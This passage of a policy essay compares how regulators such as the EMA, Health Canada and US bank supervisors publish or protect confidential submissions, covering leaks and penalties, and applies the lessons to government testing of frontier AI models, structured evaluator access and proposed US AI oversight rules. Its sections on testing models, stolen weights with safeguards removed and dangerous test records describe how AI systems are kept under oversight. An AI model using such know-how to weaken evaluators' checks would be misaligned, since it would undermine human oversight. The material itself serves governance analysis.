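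Delay is a bigger problem. Another 421 requests were still waiting for staff to start work on them, almost as many as the agency closed in the whole year.

Drug companies made 336 of the 732 requests that EMA received in 2025, more than twice as many as universities and research institutes. Consultants and lawyers, some of whom presumably work for drug companies, made another 151, and journalists made 11. A right of public access can therefore serve largely to let companies read their competitors' files. If a government AI institute released documents only on request, it might well get more requests from rival developers than from reporters.

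### How proactive publication works

EMA published about 2.4 million pages under Policy 0070 in 2025, nearly 12 times as many as it released on request. Most came from clinical study reports. The agency also publishes the company's overview and summary of its evidence, the trial protocols, the statistical methods and a sample of the form that doctors filled in for each patient.

Suppose the maker of the heart drug also applies for approval in Europe. EMA sends the company a list of the documents it expects to publish, and the company has 14 days to object that some of them fall outside the policy. The company then marks the passages it wants to hide and submits the marked copies no later than 30 days after the agency's opinion (EMA, *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)*, 2025).

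The company can propose redactions to protect commercial confidentiality or patients' privacy, and each type has its own label on the page. For a commercial redaction, the company must explain precisely how publishing the passage would undermine its economic interests. The agency generally does not consider clinical data commercially confidential (EMA's *Clinical data publication*). It has rejected proposals because the information was already public or the explanation was inadequate, and it tells companies not to black out entire paragraphs or pages (EMA's *Transparency on Clinical Data*).

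The agency's review takes up to 84 days, according to EMA's timetable. The company then submits a final version, which the agency aims to publish within 120 days of its opinion. A company unsure of its case can send sample pages beforehand to learn how the agency is likely to rule.

If EMA and the company still disagree, the company can ask an EU court for a temporary order. EMA then publishes the reports with the disputed passages hidden, and replaces that version once the court has ruled on the request. This lets the public read the undisputed material without waiting for the court, while protecting the company's secrets until a judge has considered its objection. However, EMA does not publish its decisions on proposed redactions, so readers can't see why a passage was hidden or easily check whether the agency treats companies consistently.

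Few commercial redactions remain in the published documents. EMA reported that they appeared on only 0.01% of pages in the first year of publication. Companies later proposed commercial redactions in seven of 46 procedures for Covid-19 medicines, and the agency accepted some in three of them.

These low figures may partly reflect how companies write their reports. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* relays advice from a senior official at Janssen, a drug company, that the safest way to protect confidential information is to leave it out of the report. Readers lose little if a company moves a manufacturing detail to another part of its application, but they would lose more if it described a worrying result vaguely. Bank regulators' orders became more formulaic after Congress made them public, and a developer might describe an incident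 just as cautiously if it knew an AI institute would publish the account.

EMA's two grounds for redaction would not be enough for AI evaluations. A passage that explains how to defeat a safeguard may be dangerous to publish even if it has no commercial value and identifies nobody. An institute that copied EMA's procedure would need a third ground, security, and could not rely on the developer to propose every security redaction.

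### Patients' privacy and readers' promises

Hiding patients' identities takes more judgement than hiding commercial secrets. If a rare-disease trial had only one participant in a small country, a neighbour might recognise that person from their age and date of admission. The company has to consider such clues, choose an anonymisation method and explain it in a report that EMA publishes with the trial data. In 2025 companies judged the risk qualitatively in 40 of the 92 published procedures, calculated a probability of identification in 31, and did both in 17. The other four needed no anonymisation.

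EMA checks that the company has followed its guidance but does not formally approve the method. It normally requires companies to edit *case narratives* rather than remove them, and by default to leave in the names of the adverse reactions. These narratives describe what happened to individual patients, such as those who had serious reactions. A researcher studying the heart drug may need them to judge whether the drug caused a death.

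Readers must also log in with an EMA account and accept terms of use before they can view the reports on screen or download them. The terms forbid them to identify patients or to use the reports to support their own application to sell a medicine. These terms restrict the public, whereas the PCII programme's restrictions apply mainly to the government. EMA's terms are also hard to enforce, because the agency can identify who downloaded a report but has little means of finding out what a company on another continent did with it.

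The policy applies whatever the outcome of the application. If the maker of the heart drug withdraws its application because it expects a rejection, EMA still publishes the reports. In the United States, the company could keep them confidential by continuing to work on the drug. In Europe, the company can ask for a delay if it has already resubmitted the application or has a confirmed date to resubmit it, but EMA publishes the reports once the second application ends.

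### Nearly five years without most of the reports

EMA's management board adopted Policy 0070 in October 2014, and the first reports appeared in October 2016. EMA stopped publishing reports in December 2018, when it was preparing to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, according to an EMA timeline. The pandemic then prolonged the suspension. The agency made an exception for Covid-19 medicines from October 2020 but did not resume publication for other medicines until September 2023, and then only for those with new active substances.

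In May 2025 the policy widened to cover all new applications, as well as major new uses and new versions of authorised drugs. It still excludes generic drugs, *biosimilars* (close copies of biologics) and "hybrid" products (which rely partly on another drug's data).

EMA published reports from 92 procedures in 2025, about as many as in 2024 (EMA's *Key figures in 2025*). The backlog from the years of suspension and partial operation exceeds 1,800 procedures (EMA's *CDP (Policy 0070)*). At the 2025 rate, the agency would need almost 20 years to clear it, even if it published nothing from new procedures in the meantime.

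The agency could stop publishing because Policy 0070 is its own policy, but it could not have abolished the right to request a document, which comes from legislation. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which took effect in January 2022, has since made it a legal requirement to publish results from trials authorised under it. An AI institute that promised to publish its evaluations without a statutory duty to do so could likewise drop the promise when money ran short or its priorities changed. CAISI stopped publishing most of its model assessments in 2026 without any change in the law.

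Checking redactions accounts for part of the backlog, and EMA is trying to share that work. In a pilot with Health Canada, one agency reviews the redactions and both publish the result. Each still checks any extra documents that only it has received. CAISI and the UK institute, which have already assessed a model jointly, could divide the work in a similar way if the developer agreed to let both see the material.

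In 2025, EMA also made an exception by publishing documents that Policy 0070 would not normally cover. The 209 documents were about the Covid-19 vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna, and included measurements of leftover DNA and some information on manufacturing quality. EMA consulted the companies about them.

### What a company must prove in court

On 22 January 2020, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided two cases in which three companies challenged EMA's approach to requests for documents. In the first, PTC Therapeutics had obtained a conditional authorisation for Translarna, a drug for a rare muscle-wasting disease. Another drug company then asked EMA for a study report from PTC's application, according to Jacobacci's *CJEU, C-175/18 P*. EMA decided to release the report with some passages redacted, and PTC sued. In the second, MSD Animal Health Innovation and Intervet International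 sued over toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine.

The companies argued that the law should presume such reports to be confidential in their entirety. The General Court (2018), which hears these disputes first, rejected the argument. But Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who gave the Court of Justice an independent opinion before it ruled, recommended a presumption of confidentiality, as Kelly and Ewert (2019) reported in *Clinical Trial Data Are Presumptively Confidential, Opines EU Advocate General*. His opinion surprised many observers, according to Bore (2020) in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*, and the Court of Justice did not follow it.

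*The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) explains that an EU body may presume that a whole category of documents is confidential, but can always examine each document individually instead, as EMA had done. A company that wants passages kept confidential must identify them, describe the nature, purpose and scope of the data, and explain how disclosure would be likely to harm its commercial interests in a concrete and reasonably foreseeable way. A general warning that somebody might misuse the data is not enough.

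The company also has to make its case before the agency decides. The General Court treated witness statements submitted after EMA's decision as irrelevant, and the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed, because a court judges the decision on the information the agency had at the time.

The companies also argued that release during the data exclusivity period would disrupt EMA's future decisions on generic copies. The court replied that those would be separate decisions, and that EMA had already decided on the original drugs. A company can therefore still have exclusive use of its data after they are released to the public.

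A company has to prove more under the European test than under *Argus Leader*, which dropped the need to prove competitive harm. American agencies may still have to foresee harm before they withhold a record, but in Europe the company has to explain the harm, passage by passage. A developer could probably do this for an unpublished training method, but it would have more difficulty with an unflattering safety score, because it would have to show a commercial harm more specific than embarrassment.

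However, the ruling did not forbid presumptions of confidentiality. Another EU body that received evaluations of AI models could try to presume they were confidential, if it could justify this for that type of document. EMA won partly because it had chosen to examine the reports in detail.

### Canada's law and the researcher who would not promise secrecy

Canada amended its drug legislation in 2014 through the Protecting Canadians from Unsafe Drugs Act. The act is better known as Vanessa's Law, after Vanessa Young, a teenager who died in 2000 while taking a drug for a stomach complaint. It lets the health minister disclose confidential business information about a drug, without the company's consent, to certain people whose work protects or promotes public health.

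Peter Doshi, an academic who studies how regulators evaluate drugs, used the provision to ask Health Canada for unpublished trial data on three vaccines against human papillomavirus and two influenza drugs, Tamiflu and Relenza. Health Canada would provide the data only if he signed a confidentiality agreement, according to Bereskin & Parr's *Health Canada Ordered to Release Clinical Trial Information to Researcher*. He refused, and the department denied his request.

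In *Doshi v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018), Justice Grammond of the Federal Court found for Doshi. Parliament had passed the law partly to make trial data more open, and routinely demanding secrecy would have frustrated that aim. A researcher who found a hidden danger in the data might have been unable to show other scientists the evidence.

According to Smart & Biggar, a Canadian law firm, the judge ordered Health Canada to release complete study reports and electronic datasets, including data on individual participants, for all five products. That is more than EMA publishes under Policy 0070. But the provision covers only certain recipients and gives the minister discretion, so the judgment did not give the public a general right to see trial data.

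In April 2018, Health Canada issued draft guidance on wider publication of clinical information. Under regulations that took effect in March 2019, most clinical information in a drug application stops being confidential business information once the department makes its final decision. Information stays confidential only if the company did not use it to support the proposed use of the drug, or if it describes tests or methods that only that company uses.

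A Canadian company therefore knows before it applies that most of its clinical data will lose their protection, and roughly when. American pesticide companies were in a similar position after 1978, and the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that they could not later object to terms they had accepted. Companies have more chance to argue over individual passages under the European procedure, but the Canadian regulator has a firmer legal basis for publishing the rest.

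The exception for methods would be fairly easy to apply to AI. An institute could promise to keep a developer's training methods confidential, but its test results only until the model went on sale. The rule would need a different trigger for models that a developer only uses internally, including some that automate its research.

### What researchers found in the full reports

The best-known use of full study reports concerns oseltamivir, the influenza drug sold as Tamiflu. Governments had stockpiled it for a pandemic, and Britain alone had spent more than £400 million on it. Much of the evidence for the drug came from trials that its manufacturer, Roche, had not published in full.

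In 2014 Tom Jefferson, Doshi and colleagues completed a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They used clinical study reports from EMA, Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of a similar drug, instead of relying on journal articles. They found that oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. They found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital, and about one extra person vomited for every 22 adults treated.

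The argument continued after the review. In 2015 a separate analysis in *The Lancet*, funded by a foundation that Roche supported, used individual patient records from Roche's trials. Among adults with confirmed influenza, 0.6% of those who took the drug were admitted to hospital, compared with 1.7% of those who took a placebo. The two teams had chosen different groups of patients and defined complications differently. Outsiders could at least examine those choices, which they could not have done if Roche's summaries had been the only public evidence.

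A second case is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents. The original paper, published in 2001, described the drug as "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents with major depression. In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial in the *BMJ*. Depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with a placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reanalysis also found 11 patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in the paroxetine group, whereas the original paper had reported five, under the heading "emotional lability".

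These examples are good evidence that full reports can change what doctors believe, but weaker evidence for Policy 0070, which had not yet produced any reports. The Study 329 team got its documents from GlaxoSmithKline, not from a regulator. The company had put the study report online after a legal settlement with New York State, and it later gave the team remote access to the forms doctors had completed for individual patients. In those forms, the team found harms that were missing from the study report. EMA publishes only a sample form, so a researcher working from its website might not have found these harms.

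AI institutes face a similar choice between publishing summaries, detailed reports and raw records of their evaluations. If CAISI published a full report on a test, outside researchers could check its scoring and conclusions. But they would need the model's answers to see whether an evaluator had mislabelled a dangerous response as harmless.

### Whether rivals gain

Drug companies object that publication helps competitors in countries with weaker rules on data exclusivity. A firm there could download the heart drug's study reports and use them to support its own application, and EMA's terms of use might not stop it. A competitor could also use the reports to choose patients, doses and measurements for its own trials, even if it never relied on their data in an application.

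EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade body, proposed that EMA should check commercial redactions only when someone requested the document, rather than at publication. This would have reduced EMA's work, but it would also have left the company's redactions in place until a reader challenged them, which is hard to do without knowing what was redacted.

Competitors clearly want the information, since a drug company asked for PTC's report and the industry makes more requests to EMA than any other group. But their interest doesn't show how much the original company loses. Direct evidence of losses is scarce, partly because a regulator abroad may not reveal which evidence a competitor used. PTC had a good opportunity to document the danger before EMA decided, but the Court of Justice found that PTC had not.

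Companies' redaction requests also suggest that they see little commercial risk in publishing most clinical pages. They proposed no commercial redactions in 39 of the 46 Covid-19 procedures. This evidence is not conclusive, because those companies were under unusual public scrutiny and some may have expected EMA to reject such requests.

Patients also benefit from some of what competitors learn. If one company's trial shows that a type of heart drug causes strokes, another company can abandon a similar drug before it harms anyone. EMA says it publishes partly to avoid duplicate trials. The same reasoning would support publishing an AI developer's account of how a safeguard failed, once the developer had fixed it, because other developers could then check their own models. It gives much less support to publishing a more efficient training method, which would help competitors build more capable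 models without making anyone safer.

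## Leaks, breaches and penalties

Publication rules like EMA's depend on the custodian controlling what leaves its files. Since 2020, intruders have taken documents from EMA, read the OCC's emails and broken into two of CISA's systems. All three had legal duties of confidentiality at the time, but these did not prevent the intrusions.

### Vaccine documents that leaked in altered form

In December 2020, while it was assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines, EMA disclosed that it had suffered a cyberattack. Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna acknowledged that the intruders had accessed documents about their submissions, according to RAPS (2021), a professional body for people who work in drug regulation.

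In January 2021 some of the stolen documents appeared on the internet, along with confidential emails from November about the evaluation of the vaccines. The thieves had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it. EMA explained that individual emails were authentic, but that the thieves had combined material from different users, taken screenshots from several mailboxes and added their own titles, in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines.

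The breach did not stop EMA's work. The EU had authorised two vaccines by early January, and EMA said that its timetable for Covid-19 medicines had not changed. EMA reported no commercial use of the documents, although a competitor that had used them would have been unlikely to disclose it.

A leak of doctored documents is particularly hard to rebut for an agency that publishes little. EMA could refer the public to the detailed assessment reports on its website. If someone leaked a doctored email suggesting that CAISI's staff had ignored a dangerous test result, CAISI would have to ask people to take its word or release the genuine email, perhaps revealing some of the developer's secrets.

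### The intrusion at CISA

CISA runs the PCII programme and advises other federal agencies on computer security. On 19 January 2024 it ordered them to protect themselves against weaknesses in a widely used remote-access product. Within days, an intruder had used weaknesses in the same product to get into two of CISA's own systems.

One was the CISA Gateway, which Cybersecurity Dive describes as a collection of vulnerability assessments and tools for operators of critical infrastructure. The other was the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held security plans for chemical plants.

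It is not publicly known whether the intruder could reach any PCII. The intruder may have been able to, because the Gateway held the kind of assessment that the programme protects. But CISA's director told Senator Charles Grassley in August 2024 that the agency had seen no sign that anyone improperly viewed or took records from either system. Her letter, which Grassley (2025) attached to a later request for information, does not mention PCII. The security information in the chemical tool belonged to a separate legal category, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, and plants had submitted it under a compulsory programme.

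CISA was less certain about the chemical tool than the director's letter suggests. DHS had told Congress in April that CISA could not rule out theft "with a high degree of confidence", because it could see little of what happened inside an antiquated system. "We hope that our security measures worked," a CISA official said in a webinar that July, according to The Washington Times (2024). The tool held the personal details of 506,191 people, which chemical plants had submitted for checks against terrorist watchlists.

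Some of those records dated from 2015, and the programme's legal authority had expired in July 2023, six months before the intrusion. CISA was still storing personal details that it could no longer use for new checks. An AI institute could reduce this risk by deleting a developer's material after each test, but it would then have less evidence if someone questioned the result.

CISA also took about five months to notify the people and plants affected. It had never collected contact details for the people on the vetting list, so it asked the plants to notify them, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*.

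### Twenty-one months in the OCC's email

The OCC's breach was worse, because the intruders certainly read sensitive material and had access for a long time, from May 2023 to February 2025, according to a draft letter to Congress that Bloomberg saw and Banking Dive summarised. They accessed about 150,000 emails in more than 100 accounts, including those of senior deputy comptrollers. Microsoft noticed the unusual activity and alerted the OCC, which cut off the intruders the next day.

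The OCC (2025) told the public in April that the emails and attachments included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Rodney Hood, then the acting comptroller, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and referred to possible "missed internal findings", which suggests someone may have warned the agency earlier.

The OCC announced the incident on 26 February 2025 but did not classify it as major until April. Many banks first heard of it from press reports that month, according to Sagalow (2025). Hood wrote to their chief executives on 14 April, six days after notifying Congress. He promised to tell each bank if the intruders had accessed information specific to it, and to help banks work out what they had emailed the agency during the breach.

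After the OCC was hacked, JPMorgan Chase and BNY paused electronic information sharing with it, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Bank of America reportedly did the same. Citi kept sharing information as before because it had not been sending classified information by email, a source told Banking Dive.

The banks could object only to how they delivered the information, but a developer that lost confidence in CAISI's computers could stop providing it.

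In June 2025 four financial trade groups asked the Treasury Secretary to hold regulators to security standards similar to those banks must meet. They also wanted banks to keep sensitive data on their own systems instead of sending it by email or through online portals, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). The OCC has had to repair a vulnerability affecting its own systems, including BankNet, the portal many banks use to share supervisory information.

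The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, published more detailed proposals in July 2026. Examiners would view sensitive material through software run by the bank, by screen sharing or on a visit. For the most sensitive material, the bank would give an oral briefing or a summary instead of the full file, according to PYMNTS's *BPI Urges New Safeguards for Sharing Sensitive Financial Data With Regulators*. Regulators promised that month to review some material at the bank, which meets part of the proposals.

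This is partly a return to earlier practice. SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only* notes that examiners used to inspect records on site. But an oral briefing gives an examiner little to check later, and a bank could leave awkward facts out of a summary.

### A former examiner at Goldman Sachs

Better computer security does little to stop someone who already has permission to read the files. Rohit Bansal was a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York before he joined Goldman Sachs in 2014, where he helped advise banks, including one he had helped supervise. Jason Gross, a former colleague still working at the New York Fed, gave him confidential supervisory information, and Bansal used it in his new job.

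Goldman dismissed Bansal and his supervisor and reported the matter to regulators. In 2015, Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft of government property. Each received probation and a fine of a few thousand dollars.

Goldman paid far more, agreeing in 2015 to pay New York State's financial regulator $50 million and to give up for three years certain consulting work that required access to confidential supervisory information. In 2016 the Federal Reserve fined it another $36.3 million after finding that its staff had used such information in presentations to clients and prospective clients. The Federal Reserve also began proceedings to fine Bansal's former supervisor and ban him from banking. The penalties paid to the two regulators did not compensate the bank whose information had leaked.

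Evaluators at AI institutes face the same temptation, because someone who has tested several companies' unreleased models would be a useful hire for any of those companies. CAISI could bar evaluators from working for a developer for a year after testing its models. Such a rule would not have stopped Gross, who was still at the New York Fed, and it could make evaluators harder to recruit.

### Who can be punished

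The main American penalties for disclosing or stealing information differ most in whom they cover. The table also includes the FDA's ban on revealing trade secrets.

| Sanction | Who faces it | Maximum penalty | What the injured company receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCII offence, 6 U.S.C. 673(f) | Federal officers and employees who knowingly disclose PCII without authority | A fine, one year in prison and loss of the job | Nothing under the act |
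| Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905 | Federal officers and employees, and a few people working for the government in specified roles | A fine, one year in prison and loss of the job | Nothing under the act |
| FDA trade-secret ban, 21 U.S.C. 331(j) | Anyone who reveals a protected method or process, or uses it for personal advantage | A fine and one year in prison for an ordinary first offence | Nothing under the act |
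| Theft of government property, 18 U.S.C. 641 | Anyone who steals it, or knowingly keeps stolen property for personal gain | A fine and ten years in prison, or one year if it is worth $1,000 or less | Possibly restitution, if the sentencing court finds that the company suffered a direct loss |
| Banking ban, 12 U.S.C. 1818(e) | Bank directors, employees and certain others connected with a bank | Exclusion from banking, which can be permanent | Nothing |

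The first two offences apply to officials who reveal secrets, so they generally don't cover an outside contractor who does the same. They also don't punish officials for running an insecure email system. If CAISI relied on a testing firm, its contract with the firm would have to include penalties for disclosure, or Congress would have to make disclosure by contractors an offence.

The theft statute covers outsiders, but it may not cover every kind of confidential information. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a federal appeals court threw out convictions based on leaks of a health agency's planned payment rates, holding that this confidential regulatory information was not a "thing of value" under the statute. A developer's training method has commercial value, but prosecutors would have to show that it was a thing of value belonging to the United States. That could be difficult if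 the institute had promised that the method would remain the developer's property. The Federal Reserve claims to own its supervisory information, which makes the argument easier in banking.

Bank regulators can ban a banker from the industry without a criminal trial. CAISI, by contrast, cannot stop an AI developer from hiring a person who leaked another developer's results, so it could do little beyond barring that person from its own work.

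### What the injured company can recover

A company may still be able to sue the government under more general law. After the FDA put a drug company's manufacturing secrets on its website, the D.C. Circuit let the company pursue its case under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows compensation for some wrongs by federal employees (*Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA*, 2005). The government relied on an exception for decisions that involve official discretion, but the court said FDA officials had no discretion to disclose trade secrets.

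That ruling would be harder to apply to theft by an outsider, because the government could argue that an agency's decisions about spending on computer security are discretionary. The *Monsanto* decision would not help much either, because it concerned an agency's deliberate use and publication of data. The EU law that governs EMA makes the agency liable for damage that it or its staff cause, but a company would have to prove both a sufficiently serious breach of the law and its own loss.

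The company can also sue the thief for stealing trade secrets, but only if someone has identified the thief. DHS had not identified the intruder in CISA's systems three months after the event. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service, the company is unlikely to collect damages.

### Why the stakes are higher for AI

Anyone who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine how it behaves, can run the model almost at once on suitable computers. By contrast, someone who stole Pfizer's manufacturing documents would still need a factory, skilled staff and a regulator's approval to sell a vaccine. Figures on a bank's cash reserves go out of date within months.

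A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. It can close a customer's account or repair a safeguard on its own servers, but the stolen copy keeps working on someone else's, and the thief can make more copies. If CAISI stored the weights of a model with reduced safeguards, the thief would not have to remove the safeguards. Imprisoning the responsible official for a year would not help people later attacked with the model.

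Some test results are also dangerous in themselves. An evaluator's records might include the questions that led a model to explain how to make a toxin, or a working attack on software that thousands of companies use. Leaking these records could harm people who have never dealt with the developer or the institute, whereas a leak of a bank's rating mainly hurts the bank and its customers.

Other results are less risky to leak. An average score can embarrass a company without helping an attacker, and the same is usually true of a figure for how much research the company has automated. An institute could therefore store scores on an ordinary protected system and keep dangerous prompts and attack code somewhere much harder to access.

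### Testing a model without holding it

The simplest protection against theft from a custodian is not to give the custodian the weights. An institute can test a model on the developer's computers, remotely or on the premises. The developer would still have to guard the weights against theft, but there would be no second copy to protect.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With *black-box* access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers. *Grey-box* access adds limited information about the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. *White-box* access lets the evaluator examine the internal calculations fully and retrain the model to see what it might do once modified.

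White-box testing does not always require a copy of the weights. Under *structured access*, evaluators use some white-box tools through an interface that the developer controls. For example, they might be able to measure activity inside the model but not download it.

Suppose CAISI wants to know whether an unreleased model can find flaws in water-pump software. The developer could give two evaluators temporary accounts that let them run the model with its safeguards off but not open the company's other files. The system would record what they did and disable the accounts when the test ended. If some documents were too sensitive to send, the evaluators could read them in a review room, with an escort and no wireless devices. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use such measures.

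They also recommend *separation of duties*, which means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, if one evaluator asked to take a test result out of the system, someone else would have to approve it. Such a rule would have made it harder for Gross to pass documents to Bansal, if it had applied to every file he could read. Two people can still collude, but the record of their requests would make them easier to catch.

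Controlled access reduces the risk but does not remove it. An evaluator may be able to infer a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns, or misuse a version that does not refuse requests. A person who tests models for several developers may also unintentionally carry one company's ideas to another.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven types of security risk, including model theft, accidental exposure, compromised login credentials and access that persists. It matches these risks to six types of access, from asking simple questions to using the developer's computing infrastructure, and proposes controls for developers, evaluators or both.

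Their paper, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which would benefit from tighter control over evaluators, supported the work. The paper covers only private evaluators and independent researchers. Principles such as limiting each person's access to what the task requires apply equally to a government institute, but the paper does not address evaluators that work for the state and may have secrets of their own.

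### What the evaluator loses

An evaluator with shallow access is more likely to miss a dangerous ability. A model may fail a test because it cannot do the task, because a safeguard blocked it, or because the evaluator prompted it badly. Seeing the model's reasoning and turning off its safeguards can help tell these explanations apart. So can examining its internal calculations, which black-box access does not allow. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access also makes evaluators less likely to overestimate a danger.

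Technical tools may eventually ease this trade-off. For example, a *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that can run a test without exposing the model to the evaluator or the test to the developer. But Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large-scale computation.

Testing time is also limited. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A custodian with its own copy of a model could keep testing after release if its agreement allowed it, while an evaluator using the developer's interface loses access when the developer closes the account.

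The evaluator also has to trust the developer about which model it is testing. The model behind the interface might differ from the one the developer later sells, and if the developer replaces it, nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Developers could reduce these problems by keeping old versions available for a fixed period and letting evaluators check that a version has not changed.

Testing on the developer's computers can also expose the institute's secrets. If evaluators type their questions into the company's system, its staff may be able to read them and train the next model to do well on the same test. Classified questions about weapons are a bigger problem, because the institute may not be able to put them on a private company's ordinary computers. It would then need an approved system on the developer's premises, or it would have to move the model to a government system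 and accept the risk of holding it.

The public may lose access to records, because FOIA does not cover files that stay with the developer. If evaluators read an incident log in a developer's review room and take away only a short note, a requester can ask for the note but probably not the log. An inspector general investigating a missed warning could not see the log either if the developer had deleted it. The Federal Reserve could review its mistakes in supervising Silicon Valley Bank because it still had the supervisory letters. An AI institute that leaves most of the evidence with developers would need an agreement that requires them to keep it and lets the institute inspect it again.

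## What current AI proposals say about confidentiality

Developers and institutes need written terms on who keeps test records and who may use them. In June 2026 an executive order directed federal agencies to write such terms for early access to powerful models. Members of Congress, California's legislature and several research and advocacy groups have also produced rules or proposals. Most of these cover what developers must report in more detail than what officials may do with the reports.

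### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 invites developers to let the government examine *covered frontier models*, meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets. Participating developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

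*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirements on use are the most valuable, because general law puts so few limits on what an agency may do with a company's information. But the order does not specify the requirements. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework and required them only to consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent.

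The administration met the deadline but kept the framework secret. A White House official confirmed in August that it was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops foreign governments from getting access to the models. The answer matters to the UK institute, which has tested a model jointly with CAISI.

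Outsiders therefore can't check whether the agencies wrote a real use restriction. Developers that have seen the framework may know, but they can't point to a public rule if an agency later ignores it. The PCII rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations, where a company's lawyers can read them before the company submits any information.

The order creates no new FOIA exemption, which only Congress could do. But the NSA and its partners assess cyber capabilities through a classified process, and FOIA exempts properly classified records, so a requester would have little chance of getting the results. The order doesn't require anyone to publish a summary. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

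A developer could not sue under the order if an official leaked its model or misused its test results, because under section 5 the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. The developer would need a separate contract with the agency or a claim under some other law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. It also predicts that participating companies will face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models. Both points suggest that the missing terms on cybersecurity and use matter at least as much as those on disclosure.

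Developers would have a safer way to share some information. Because CISA is one of the lead agencies, a developer that finds a flaw in a water company's software could report it to CISA as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), and existing law would limit how the report could be used. The framework's terms would still cover the model itself.

The order rules out using its framework as authority for mandatory licensing, but Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers who believe officials may delay a release after seeing the test results have a reason to volunteer as little as possible. A published limit on how officials may use the results would ease that worry, although no government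 is likely to promise to ignore evidence of an imminent attack.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a statutory basis for CAISI in his discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes two main flows of confidential information.

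Developers would report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CAISI would also receive reports from *independent verification organisations*, private auditors that it would license to check large developers' safety practices. The developers would have to give these auditors sufficient access to company material.

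State attorneys general could choose to receive both the incident reports and the audit reports. This is much wider onward sharing than the PCII programme allows without a submitter's consent. Each attorney general who opted in would hold another copy and could sue to stop violations of the act's transparency rules. The auditors could also refer violations to these attorneys general.

The office's summary mentions no FOIA exemption, no override of state disclosure laws and no limit on using a report against the developer that filed it. A requester in a state with a broad public records law might therefore ask the state for a copy that CAISI could withhold. The arrangement makes sense if the main aim is to enforce the law, since an attorney general can't act on unreported violations. But it would encourage developers to have their lawyers write the first account of every incident.

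The draft would also require developers to publish a report on the risks of each new frontier model before or when they deploy it. They could redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. EMA's procedure has no security ground for redactions, but EMA checks a company's redactions before publication. The summary of the draft describes no such check.

The FRONTIER Act, a later version, is stricter in some ways and more protective in others. Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four other members on 23 July 2026. They developed it as part of the same framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations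 are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

PolicyRisk's summary of the *FRONTIER Act* lists a FOIA exemption for assessment reports and supporting material that the under secretary receives. The under secretary would also have 180 days to set up a confidential way to report critical safety incidents. The summary doesn't list incident reports under the exemption, so their protection may depend on how the bill defines supporting material. If the exemption doesn't cover them, the government would have to rely on Exemption 4 to withhold them.

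The public would learn more under this bill than it does from CAISI's current practice. Large developers would commission an independent audit every year and, within 30 days, publish a high-level summary and a redacted version of the audit report. They could also redact the reports they publish about new models, but would have to give the under secretary unredacted copies. The under secretary could therefore see what a developer had withheld from the public, which nobody can do when a developer leaves an awkward result out of its system card.

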